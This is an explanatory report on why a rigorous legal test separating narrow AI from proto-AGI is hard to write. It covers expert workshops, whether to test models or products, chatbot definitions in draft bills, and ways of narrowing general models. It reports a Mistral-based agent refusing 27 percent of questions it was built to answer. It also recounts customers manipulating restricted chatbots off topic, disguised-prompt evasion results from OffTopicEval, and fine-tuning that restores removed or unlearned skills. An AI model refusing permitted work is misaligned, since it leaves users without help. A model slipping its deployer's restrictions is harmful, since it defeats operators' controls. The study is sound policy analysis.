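# Why a rigorous test separating narrow AI from proto-AGI systems is so hard to write

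## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

Researchers commonly divide artificial intelligence into two kinds. Narrow AI is competent only within one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions of AGI differ, which starts to matter once a law depends on them. Proto-AGI falls short of AGI but is a large advance toward it. A government that feared AGI and wanted to keep useful narrow systems legal would need a test to distinguish them. It would have to apply the test before AGI existed, so in practice the test has to identify proto-AGI.

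Goertzel and Pitt, two AGI developers, doubted that anyone could write a rigorous test separating narrow AI from proto-AGI. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), they asked at precisely what level of intelligence a government would ban a conversational search interface, an automated call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot. They had no answer and thought nobody else did either.

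### Goertzel and Pitt's argument

The question comes from a passage by Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt on why governments are unlikely to stop AGI development. They were hardly neutral, because they worked on OpenCog, an open-source project that aimed at AGI, and their paper recommends developing AGI sooner rather than later. Readers can still check the argument step by step.

Goertzel and Pitt imagine an objector who complains that banning AI in practical products is very different from banning autonomous systems that could kill everyone. They agree that the concepts are clearly different, but reply that this does not provide a test, and that AI professionals had drawn no clear border between narrow AI and AGI. OpenCog was hard to classify because its developers explicitly aimed at AGI, but its learning modules also worked as narrow AI, and the developers had built some of them largely for that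 use. An inspector who found one of these modules in a commercial product would have trouble deciding whether it counted as narrow AI or AGI.

Narrow AI is valuable, nearly always harmless, and present in almost every part of the economy. Goertzel and Pitt find it hard to imagine the US government forcing people back from Google to the AltaVista of 1997 on the grounds that modern search is a step toward AGI. They also argue that Wall Street would not give up its trading systems while foreign competitors kept theirs, and that a ban on AI-based trading would be hard to enforce, since a hedge fund programmer could replace the approved linear regression with something better. They contrast this with nuclear power, which governments did manage to slow because the banned technology was very clearly defined and confined to one sector, and its risks were immediate.

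They conclude that no rule separating narrow AI from proto-AGI is clear enough to put into government policy, and that a ban broad enough to do without such a rule would hit narrow AI and so is unworkable. (They also argue that if one country slowed down, others would speed up. That objection would survive even a perfect test.)

The economic step depends on the one before it. With a good test, a government could ban other systems and leave search engines and trading systems alone, so their value would be no obstacle to the ban. The central question is therefore whether such a test can exist. Goertzel and Pitt's main outside evidence on this point is two workshops where experts discussed how to evaluate general intelligence.

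### What the two workshops produced

The earlier workshop met at the University of Michigan in October 2008, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, by Laird, Wray and colleagues, summarises the discussion and names thirteen participants, including Goertzel. Goertzel and Pitt remark that this meeting reached even less distinct conclusions than the later one. That's true, but the participants deliberately left proposing specific tests to future meetings.

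They did give a useful account of the difficulty. No single task defines human-level intelligence. A general system has to be competent at many things and will rarely be optimal at any of them. Broad competence is harder to define and measure than narrow excellence, even within one field. A system with some general competence in chess, for example, should be able to play, teach, comment on a game and learn variants of the rules. To score a system for generality (the breadth of tasks it can do, not how well it does any one of them), a tester would need a measure of how diverse a set of tasks is. Laird and colleagues report that no such measure existed.

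The Michigan paper also raises a concern about where good performance comes from. A system may do well because its general machinery is good, or because engineers supplied the right knowledge for the task. The paper suggests measuring both how well a system performs a new task and how much extra knowledge, training or re-engineering it needs first. This is the closest the paper comes to a way of telling narrow systems from general ones, but it remained a suggestion.

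Goertzel and Itamar Arel organised the later workshop, held at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville in October 2009. This group did look for a dividing line. The Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a participant's report, says they began by trying to define tasks that a general intelligence could do but no hand-coded narrow program could. According to the report, the main obstacle was that nobody really knew how intelligence works or which of its parts are essential.

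The published result is a roadmap, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012). Its twelve co-authors worked at organizations including IBM Research, universities in the United States and Germany, and small AI companies. The roadmap describes seven scenarios, each combining a set of tasks with an environment to do them in. In one, a system learns unfamiliar video games using only the picture, the sound and the controller. In others, a robot or virtual character goes through preschool, a system works through the grade-school reading curriculum and its ordinary assessments, or a system attends a high-school class through an avatar.

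The best-known test is the Wozniak test, named after a remark by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A robot arrives at the door of a house it has never seen, explains itself to the householder, finds the kitchen and the coffee things, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. The participant who proposed the test conceded that programmers could hand-code most of the skills involved, but argued that building a coffee maker into the robot would be far cheaper, so the only economical way to pass is to build a robot that can learn any similar chore. This seems right, but it means the test separates general from narrow AI by what a sensible developer would pay for, and a developer with an unusual budget or motive could pass it with a narrow system.

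Adams and colleagues saw a broader version of the same problem. If the test is a long list of tasks, a developer can write a specialised program for each one and add a simple switch to choose between them. They answered that many of the tasks would involve learning, so even the bundled programs would have to learn a great deal, but they did not claim to have ruled the trick out.

The group settled on a looser evaluation for several reasons. They had no agreed starting point or target. They drew up fourteen areas of competence, from perception to social interaction, but called the list intuitive and wrote that a precise one was beyond the science of the day. Research programmes also pursued the same competencies in very different orders, so any fixed sequence of milestones would have favoured some programmes over others. The group therefore proposed a qualitative judgement across many tasks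 in several scenarios. Developers whose system did well in half of the competency areas could claim very substantial progress, and at 90 percent they could claim to be almost there. The group wrote that there was no obvious way to turn this into a precise measure. *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011) had already suggested a reason for pessimism, which was that a half-finished general system may lose to a simple specialised one on any given task.

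I think a lawyer would naturally respond that this record gives less support than Goertzel and Pitt imply to the claim that no test can exist, and that response is fair.

Both groups wanted to measure research progress for colleagues, and Goertzel took part in both. Neither was trying to write a law, which needs a single cutoff rather than a percentage of the way to human level. The record does show that the experts badly wanted a task that only a general system could do and were unable to agree on one.

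One of the Knoxville group's examples is now out of date. The group considered Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, to be narrow AI because moving its technology to call-centre support would have taken significant reprogramming. After 2012, developers came to build many products on one shared general-purpose model instead of engineering each one separately. A regulator who asks how intelligent a call-centre agent is may now be asking about the same model that answers questions in a general chatbot.

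### Models, products and compute

A model is the part of an AI system that comes out of training. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear, consistent definition of "AI model" or "AI system". They propose that a model consists of its parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and its architecture, which is the plan of calculation that uses them. They define a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

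A product is the whole system a user interacts with, including the model and its instructions, tools, filters and interface. ChatGPT is a product, and in 2023 the model inside it was GPT-3.5. When Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT that year over the personal data used in training, OpenAI got the service reinstated by adding disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the data may already have been embedded in the model, which the disclosures did not change.

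A general-purpose model is one on which developers can build many different products. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a variety of tasks rather than specialising in one function or domain. This definition is good enough for a glossary but would not settle a court case, because it leaves open how many tasks make a variety and how different they have to be.

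Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on additional data, usually to suit it to a specific task, and changes the model's parameters. Giving a model instructions, such as "answer only questions about billing", does not change its parameters, although a customer might not notice the difference between a fine-tuned model and an instructed one.

A harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test. It may supply a web browser, a place to keep notes, or the chance to try again after a failure. A model that fails a long task with one attempt and no tools may pass with a better harness, so a test result reflects the model and harness together.

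Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The measure appeals to regulators because a developer can count operations without finding out what the model can do. The obvious objection to relying on the count is that it doesn't measure what the model can do.

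### Four demands on a legal test

"Rigorous" can mean several things. For a test that decides whether a product is legal, it comes down to four demands:

1. The test gives a definite answer, so that two competent officials who examine the same system reach the same verdict.
2. The test tracks the danger that led the legislature to act.
3. An official can carry it out with the information, time and money that an agency has.
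4. It survives people trying to get round it.

The first three have roots in existing law. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) derived six requirements for legal definitions from principles of EU and US law and from good legislative practice. One is precision, which in the United States rests on the vagueness doctrine. Under that doctrine, as the Supreme Court put it in 1926, a statute fails if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". Another is practicability. Schuett's example of a failure is the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, because courts could not run one every time they had to decide whether the law covered a system.

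Schuett, a legal scholar, applied the same standard to AGI. The decisive feature of AGI is the generality of its intelligence, and he doubted that any definition of generality could meet the requirements, mainly because he expected it to be highly vague. Two AGI developers reached much the same doubt through different reasoning.

The fourth demand is not on Schuett's list. The nearest item is flexibility, which means that a definition should accommodate technical progress, but this does not address companies that may try to avoid the law. In the workshop scenarios, a researcher who cheats on the Wozniak test wants a narrow robot to look general, but under a ban a developer gains by making a general system look narrow. For example, a robot that could learn any household chore but refuses to make coffee would fail the Wozniak test and so escape a ban based on it.

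A drafter can easily meet any one demand by giving up the others. A ban on every program above a certain file size would be unambiguous and simple to enforce, but file size has little to do with danger. A panel of experts could judge each system by how dangerous it is, but two panels might well disagree, and a company could not know in advance what it was allowed to build.

### Two kinds of error

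A false positive is a harmless system that the test bans, and a false negative is a dangerous system that it lets through. Schuett calls the corresponding faults in a legal definition over-inclusiveness and under-inclusiveness, and ties over-inclusiveness to the EU principle of proportionality, which forbids rules that go further than their purpose requires.

Because narrow AI is nearly always harmless, as Goertzel and Pitt observe, even a low false-positive rate can mean that most bans are mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator tests 10,000 products, of which 10 are dangerous, and that the test catches all 10 but wrongly bans only 1 percent of the rest. The regulator then bans about 100 harmless products and 10 dangerous ones, so roughly ten out of every eleven bans are mistakes. Someone who thinks a single missed system could be catastrophic may accept those mistakes, but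 the call-centre operators probably won't.

### Six systems to try a test on

A proposed rule is easier to judge against particular systems than in the abstract. Six of them cover most of the difficulties:

- A general chatbot, which answers questions on almost any subject and is the modern counterpart of Goertzel and Pitt's search interface.
- A call-centre agent, which handles one company's customer enquiries, often with a general-purpose model underneath.
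- A household robot, which cleans and tidies and has to cope with homes it has never seen.
- A protein-structure model, which predicts the shapes of proteins and does work of great scientific value within one narrow field.
- A chess engine, which plays far better than any person and does nothing else.
- A 2026 frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its year, before anyone has built a particular product on it.

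Goertzel and Pitt's phrase "level of intelligence" is ambiguous when applied to this list. If "level" means skill at a task, the chess engine would be the first system banned and the household robot, which is still clumsy, would be among the last. If it means breadth, the chess engine would not be banned however well it plays, and the call-centre agent would be the hard case, because a model that may be broad is doing a narrow job.

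## Choosing what is tested: the model or the product

A regulator testing the call-centre agent must first decide whether to test the product that customers talk to or the general-purpose model inside it. The choice hardly matters for the chess engine or the protein-structure model, because neither is built on a broader model. But developers now build products like the chatbot, the call-centre agent and the household robot on general-purpose models, so testing the product and testing the model can give opposite verdicts.

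### How developers build the three everyday products

The general chatbot has the fewest additions. Its developer trains a general-purpose model, trains it further to hold a conversation and decline some requests, and connects tools such as web search. The developer also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Filters may check the model's inputs and outputs.

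Changing the wording of a system prompt can alter how a product behaves, though one is much looser than ordinary program code. A HeraldNet column describes a system prompt as a set of guidelines that can nudge a language model but not control it. The column's example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. A new system prompt caused Grok to rant about a nonexistent genocide of white people in South Africa, whatever users asked about. xAI said nobody had authorised the prompt, and then fixed it.

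The call-centre agent adds more layers on top of the same kind of model. Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Helping Customers in Distress*, describe one they built at the British bank NatWest. It questions customers who report a suspicious payment and sorts each case into fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive. The team used Claude, Gemini and GPT models from outside developers and did no training or fine-tuning of its own. The agent is specialised for fraud cases mostly through its prompt, which has separate parts that give it a role, set standards of behaviour, lay out the order of questions, and list things it must not do.

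The team put separate safeguards around this. A second agent, also running on a language model, watches for customers who are vulnerable or want to stop, and directs them to another channel such as a specialist phone line. Amazon's Bedrock service filters out harmful and manipulative content. The bank's own input controls block requests for unauthorised products, questions about internal processes, and messages in any language other than English. The language restriction suggests that the underlying model can handle other languages, since the bank would otherwise have no need to block them.

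Atreya and colleagues also swapped the model, running five different ones on about 3,000 cases with simulated customers and comparing the results with the bank's older phone-menu system. Classification accuracy rose by 20.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3 and by 30.6 percent with GPT-5, with the other three in between. The product stayed recognisably the same throughout, so "the model inside the NatWest agent" could have meant any of at least five models during development.

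Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, can use a different model from one question to the next. Amazon, which renamed the assistant Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, says a router sends each query to Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova or a custom model that draws on the store's catalogue. The assistant also retrieves material from newspapers and magazines, tracks parcels, explains refunds and can buy an item without further approval once its price falls to a target.

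A household robot differs from both, because its developers do change the model's parameters. It usually runs on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes one such model, which Google's developers made by fine-tuning Gemini, the company's general-purpose model, on a large set of robot recordings labelled with the actions taken, together with other multimodal data. Most of the model runs in the cloud, and a smaller component on the robot turns its output into motion. The model can do a variety of short manual tasks and works with different robot bodies. The developers trained it again for longer and more delicate tasks.

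Other robot models are built the same way. The review *Vision Language Action Models in Robotic Manipulation* (2025) lists OE-VLA, which starts from LLaVA, a general model for images and text, and takes its language module from the Qwen family. SmolVLA starts from SmolVLM2 and is light enough to run on an ordinary processor. One version of Gemini Robotics runs entirely on the robot, so an inspector could not count on finding the model in a data centre.

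Only testing can show how much of the parent model's breadth survives this extra training, and the answer may differ from robot to robot. The model in the NatWest agent certainly keeps all of its breadth, although the prompt and filters restrict how it is used.

### What happens when customers go off topic

In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, when he noticed that its chat window was "powered by ChatGPT". He wanted to see how general it was. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), he asked for a Python script and got one. Other people then tried the chatbot, and one got it to agree to sell a car for a dollar.

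The vendor, Fullpath, disputed the impression this left. Its chief executive, Horwitz (2023), counted 3,000 attempts to make the chatbot say silly things and wrote in *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral* that 99 percent had failed. He had a product to defend, but Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often refused and kept to the subject of cars. Even if his figures are right, about 30 attempts succeeded.

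Both accounts fit the way such a product is built. A car dealer's chatbot doesn't need Python, but the ability came with the general-purpose model. Fullpath added layers around the model to restrict it to cars, and they mostly worked. The chatbot was therefore narrow about 99 percent of the time under hostile questioning, and presumably more often with ordinary shoppers, even though the underlying model was never narrow.

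A later case at the clothing retailer Gap shows how small the difference between the two states can be. The Information reported that a user had persuaded Gap's chatbot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. Sierra, which supplied the chatbot, said the same person had attacked the agents of more than a dozen of its clients. According to EMARKETER's *Gap's AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, Sierra said its abuse detection had stopped every attempt except the one on Gap, where the guardrails had been "inadvertently misconfigured". Sierra corrected the configuration and the chatbot stayed online. If this account is right, Gap's agent differed from the others only by a configuration error.

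These are anecdotes, and companies rarely publish their logs. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured the same weakness systematically. They wrote system prompts for 21 single-purpose agents, each with a role, permitted and forbidden subjects, and rules for resisting manipulation, and ran them on 20 models with publicly available parameters. Each agent received 50 questions within its job and 3,351 outside it, the latter taken from a standard set of exam questions. They then reworded the outside questions to look like part of the agent's job while still asking for the same information.

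Disguising the off-topic questions made the models much less likely to refuse them. In English, the largest Qwen-3 model refused 99 percent of the plain questions but only 29 percent of the disguised ones. Llama-3.3 (70B) refused 70 and 4 percent. Mistral (24B) did best, refusing almost 100 and 76 percent, but it also refused 27 percent of the questions the agent was supposed to answer.

That last number is the price of being strict. Lei and colleagues combined the two kinds of failure in one score, the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate for proper questions, *A*, and the average refusal rate for improper ones, *R*:

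$$\text{score} = \frac{2AR}{A + R}$$

Qwen-3 scored 77.8 and Mistral 80.0, so a permissive agent and an overcautious one received similar scores. This is sensible for a company choosing a model, but a legislature worried about dangerous systems would hardly consider a wrongly refused billing question as bad as a successful escape.

Only a prompt restricted the agents in this experiment, whereas a bank or retailer also adds filters. One such filter is a separate model that checks whether the conversation has gone off topic. *Don't Shoot The Breeze* (2026) describes one for customer service, which examines each new sentence from the customer or the chatbot and flags, for example, a request for pizza in the middle of a conversation about a refund. The checker has to look beyond neighbouring sentences, because a customer may supply a serial number that the chatbot asked for several turns earlier.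 Better filters and newer models would lower the numbers that Lei and colleagues found, but the restriction would still come from something that a company can adjust. In *OffTopicEval*, for example, extra wording in the prompt improved Llama-3.3's results by as much as 41 percent without any retraining.

### A statutory attempt: Senator Blackburn's exemption

In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee proposed a draft federal AI law, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. She said the president had asked her to draft it as "just a guideline" for where to start (Roll Call, 2026). The draft contains a definition meant to separate general chatbots from narrow ones. Developers of chatbots that meet the definition would not face a ban, but they would have to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and the Federal Trade Commission would set minimum safeguards. Writing the definition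 still raises the problem that Goertzel and Pitt described.

The definition covers any interactive computer service or software application that accepts open-ended input, gives "adaptive or context-responsive output", and produces responses that are not fully predetermined by the developer or operator. A service is exempt only if its responses are "limited to contextualized replies" and it is also "unable to respond on a range of topics outside of a narrow specified purpose".

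Suppose a company runs a call-centre agent like NatWest's, and no customer has yet got it off topic. The agent falls within the basic definition because a language model composes its answers afresh. The first limb of the exemption is hard to apply, since the draft's general definitions don't explain what a contextualised reply is. If it means a reply that takes account of the conversation, the limb excludes nothing, because every modern chatbot gives such replies and the basic definition already requires output that responds to context. If it means a reply confined to the customer's case and the company's business, the agent seems to pass. On the second limb, an inspector who asks about cookery and French history and gets refusals would probably conclude that the agent can't respond outside its purpose.

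Now a customer disguises a programming question as a billing query and receives a working Python script. On the narrower reading of the first limb, the agent's replies are no longer limited in the required way. The second limb depends on what "unable" means:

- **The agent normally refuses.** On this reading one script changes little. The company can point to thousands of refusals, and a single subject is arguably not "a range of topics". The Chevrolet chatbot is a harder case, because Horwitz concedes that users also got a poem out of it and a recommendation to buy a Tesla.
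- **Nobody can get the agent to respond.** On this reading the script proves that the company never qualified. Nothing in the software changed between the day before the customer's question and the day after, so if the agent was able to write Python afterwards, it was able to do so before.

The stricter reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word, but it would exempt only a small group of systems, such as language models trained from scratch on one subject. Almost any agent that runs on a general-purpose model would not qualify, and an old-fashioned chatbot with canned answers doesn't need the exemption because its predetermined responses put it outside the basic definition. Courts tend to avoid readings that make a clause pointless, so a judge might well prefer the looser one, which would exempt a general-purpose model with a reasonably good filter.

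The looser reading also has a problem, because a product's legal status can change without anyone deciding to change it. Gap's chatbot would have lost the exemption when someone misconfigured its guardrails and regained it when Sierra fixed them. For part of that time, the company responsible evidently did not know anything was wrong.

The phrase "narrow specified purpose" also leaves much to whoever specifies the purpose. A shop that sells nearly everything can claim that nearly every subject is relevant to its business. Amazon offers "What's the weather in Rome in April?" as an example of a question that Rufus can handle, on the grounds that it informs a shopping trip. When Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* treated a question about two processor designs as off topic, a reader objected that comparing products is what a shopping assistant is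 for.

Other legislatures have faced the same choice of wording. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026), a survey of chatbot bills, finds that most bills in a family that includes proposals in Oklahoma, Missouri, Hawaii and Florida have an exclusion for contextualised replies on narrow topics. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives and one in the South Dakota Legislature exempt software "designed to" give outputs on a narrow topic. Under that wording, the Chevrolet chatbot stays exempt even after it writes Python, because its developer meant it to talk about cars. Developers could predict much more easily whether their software is exempt, but their intentions are weak evidence of what the model can do.

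Tennessee General Assembly's *SB 1700* (2026) defines its coverage by use and excludes systems that an organisation runs "solely for customer service". Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* raises a general problem with such exclusions, which is that one chatbot often serves several purposes at once. A customer support tool may also answer general questions, and whether it is excluded then depends on how "solely" is interpreted.

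### What each choice lets through and what it bans

All of these bills classify a service or an application, so they test products. For a law that protects customers from bad advice this is reasonable, because customers only ever meet the product. A ban on proto-AGI has a different aim, and the choice of object matters more. Suppose that a test can recognise breadth and bans whatever is too broad. The six systems would fare roughly as follows:

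| System | If the regulator tests the product | If the regulator tests the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General chatbot | Banned | Banned |
| Call-centre agent | Legal while its filters hold | Banned |
| Household robot | Probably legal, if it only does chores | Depends on whether a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's verdict |
| Protein-structure model | Legal | Legal |
| Chess engine | Legal | Legal |
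| 2026 frontier model | No product to test yet | Banned |

Developers can evade a product test in an obvious way. A developer whose chatbot is banned can give the same model a new system prompt and a topic filter, and sell it as a billing assistant. If the model is dangerous, it is still running, and anyone who controls the prompt can turn the billing assistant back into a chatbot in minutes. A developer could also keep a frontier model for its own use and never release a product.

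A tester could attack each product as a determined user would. That would catch careless vendors, but it would also let a company make a model legal by improving its filter. This is a strange result if the law is meant to keep certain models from existing.

Testing the model closes these gaps at a high price. Horwitz told Business Insider that several hundred car dealers were using Fullpath's chatbots, all on top of ChatGPT. A ban on the model beneath them would remove every one, along with any bank or shop that relied on the same model. Goertzel and Pitt's economic argument returns here in a stronger form than in 2012. With a shared model, even a precise rule hits useful narrow AI, because the useful product and the banned object contain the same parameters. Some companies could switch models, as the NatWest team did in its experiments, but only if a legal model were good enough. (A developer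 might also try to remove the unwanted skills from the model itself, or a law might regulate the company and not the technology. Both have problems of their own.)

A model test also needs a rule for derivatives. If a fine-tuned model is exempt from the ban on the original, a developer can escape the ban with a short training run. If the ban covers every derivative, banning Gemini also bans the household robot built from it, even if the robot has lost most of what Gemini could do.

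Which error is worse depends on which danger the legislature fears. If it fears that members of the public might misuse a capable system, filters and instructions offer real protection, and testing the product is sensible. But a filter on the customer's chat window does very little to stop the system from acting on its own or someone from stealing the parameters, so a legislature worried about those dangers has to test the model itself.

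A law can also set different duties for those who develop a model and those who deploy it in a product. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Blackburn's office, says the draft would make developers liable for harm from defective design or a failure to warn, and could make a company that deploys a system liable if it substantially modifies the system or deliberately misuses it. This works fairly well for compensation, because a court can divide the blame after the harm has happened, but lawmakers writing a ban have to decide in advance whether the model may exist.

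### Many narrow services can add up to a general one

The argument so far has assumed that a broad product needs a broad model. K. Eric Drexler gave reasons to doubt this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described an alternative to the usual picture of AGI as a single agent that can do everything, which he called comprehensive AI services. Developers build a growing range of systems that each perform a bounded task, and some of these systems help develop others. Together, the services can eventually do whatever a general agent could, although no single service is general.

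So a regulator cannot clear a product by testing each of its parts separately. Suppose the law permits any system that can do at most ten kinds of task. A company builds a hundred services that each do ten, and adds a router that decides which service receives a request. Every service is legal, and so is the router, which appears to be the narrowest system because it only chooses where to send requests. Together, they give the customer a product that can do a thousand kinds of task.

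The Knoxville group worried that a similar bundle could be used to fake generality. A regulator enforcing a ban would need to catch the bundle, and whether its generality is "real" matters little if the assembled product can do the same things as a general model. Amazon's router, which chooses between several models, already has this basic structure, although some of those models are broad.

A tester who evaluates the assembled product has to decide which services it includes. The services may belong to different companies and call one another over the internet, and a user may have connected them. A collection that can develop new services is even harder to test, because it may be able to do more tasks a month after the test. The tester would have to count its ability to add tasks as well as the tasks it can already do.

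Drexler thought such a collection would be easier to manage than a single general agent, because services with bounded tasks need not add up to one system pursuing its own goals. A legislature that fears autonomous agents might therefore leave the collection alone. One that fears anyone having broad capabilities would have to test the services together, even if each one looks narrow.

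## Requiring that a general model be made narrow

A legislature could let companies keep using a shared model only if someone first removes the skills their products don't need. Users can't get a call-centre agent with no programming ability to write Python, even if its filters are badly configured. For such a rule to work, developers must be able to make a model that is good at one job and bad at the others, and an inspector must be able to confirm that the other skills are gone, not just hidden.

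The chess engine and the protein-structure model would pass, because their developers never gave them other skills. The call-centre agent is a much harder case because it has to understand whatever a customer types.

### Why some narrow skills need broad training

The strongest systems in almost any field are now general. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, point out that the best coding models can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. Developers may build general models for convenience, since one model can serve many customers. Some narrow skills may also be hard to learn without broad training, and Michaud et al. built an artificial task to see whether that can happen.

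The network receives a string of ones and zeros. The first four are switches and the other 64 are data. Each switch is tied to its own four data positions. When one switch is on, the network has to say whether the number of ones in those four positions is odd or even, which is called their parity. When all four switches are on, it has to give the parity of all sixteen positions. The large problem can be built from the small ones:

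$$y = p_1 \oplus p_2 \oplus p_3 \oplus p_4$$

Here each *p* is the answer to one of the small problems (1 for odd, 0 for even), and ⊕ combines them by the same odd-or-even rule.

Suppose a customer wants a model with only the sixteen-position skill. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on examples of that problem alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. When they added examples of the four small problems, 27 of 40 networks learned the large one, usually within 200 million examples. They explain that a network first learns the small parities in an early layer and then combines the four answers in a later one, so it never has to learn the parity of all sixteen positions at once. Networks with only one hidden layer learned more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded.

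Parity is an extreme case, because a network that takes account of fifteen of the sixteen positions still does no better than guessing. In most real skills, partial progress improves performance somewhat. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and note that self-driving cars don't need to train on a large body of general text. So the experiment shows that broad training can be necessary for a narrow skill, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

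Even so, a drafter can't safely require developers to train only on narrow data, because that might rule out some useful narrow products. The alternative is to let developers train a broad model and narrow it afterwards. But then the broad model exists in the developer's data centre for a while, which a ban on proto-AGI is meant to prevent.

### Why unwanted skills don't come out cleanly

Narrowing a trained network would be easy if each skill had its own neurons, the small units that make up the network's layers. A developer could delete, or prune, the neurons for the unwanted skills. Michaud and colleagues tried this on networks that had learned two families of parity problems. They ranked the neurons by how much each mattered to the first family, deleted the least important, and briefly retrained the network on the first family to repair the damage.

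The second family often partly survived. How much survived depended on the random numbers that training started from, and in some networks the two families separated cleanly. Two developers could therefore follow the same procedure and get different results, so an inspector would have to certify each model rather than approve the method.

Further training with a penalty on the parameters worked better:

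$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

Each group *g* contains all the parameters attached to one neuron. The penalty favors setting all the parameters of some neurons to zero over shrinking every neuron a little. Michaud and colleagues could no longer recover the second family from the network they examined after applying this penalty, however much or little they pruned.

They also compared pruning with distillation, in which a new and usually smaller network learns to imitate a larger one's outputs. One goal was a small network that recognised only even handwritten digits, with 97 percent accuracy. The other was a language model specialised in Python code, which they made either by pruning a one-billion-parameter Llama model (from Meta's family of models with public parameters) or by distilling from an eight-billion-parameter one. Pruning gave better results for a given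 size and amount of data in both cases, though they describe the language-model result as tentative.

Surprisingly, deleting random parts of the Llama model worked about as well, after repair training, as deleting the parts that mattered least for Python. The model's Python ability was evidently not confined to a few neurons that a developer could keep.

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the pruned digit and language models on anything outside the narrow task. For a regulator, this is a large gap in the comparison, because a small model that writes good Python may still contain a good deal of chemistry knowledge.

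### Leaving the skills out from the start

A developer can instead remove a subject from the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) for biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often words). Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation required.

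The filtered models scored no better than chance on one form of a test of the removed knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtering also withstood up to 10,000 steps (about 300 million tokens) of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as treatments applied after training did.

Filtering training data more finely removes more of a model's ability in the target subject but can also weaken its ability in related ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed individual tokens. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth.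 Token filtering slightly reduced the model's ability in biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep, but had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

Two more recent results give reason to doubt that durability. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models related to the protein-structure model. Performance on other proteins barely changed, but further training restored the lost ability even in their largest, three-billion-parameter model, for $47 to $79 of computing.

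*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added a second defence to filtering by repeatedly pushing the model away from medical text during training. At about one billion parameters, undoing both defences took 2.09 million tokens of further training, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed to undo filtering alone. That is a real improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is still very little compared with the roughly 20 billion used in the model's original training.

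### Removing them afterwards

Unlearning starts with a finished model and trains it to do badly on chosen subjects. It is far cheaper than training a new model and needs few labelled examples, but the results so far have not lasted. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports an earlier conclusion that these methods mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a test where further training recovered more than 88 percent of what the methods had supposedly removed. In Rathi and Radford's comparison, a leading unlearning method withstood only one-thirteenth as much further training as their best filter did.

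Some treatments also fail by accident. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a method applied after training, quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on unrelated text. A company that adapted a certified narrow model to its own documents could unintentionally make it broad again, much as Gap's chatbot became broad through a configuration error.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show why an inspector would struggle to detect any of this. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the difference was close to zero. An inspector who only put questions to the two models at that point would have seen almost no difference between them. But when both models were then trained on Korean,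 the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

### Copying the wanted skills into a new network

Distillation solved much of this problem. Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning to suppress the unwanted skill, then trained a new network with random starting parameters to imitate the resulting model. The new network learned the wanted behaviour without most of the hidden skill. In some cases it was nearly as hard to retrain in that skill as a model that had never seen the unwanted data.

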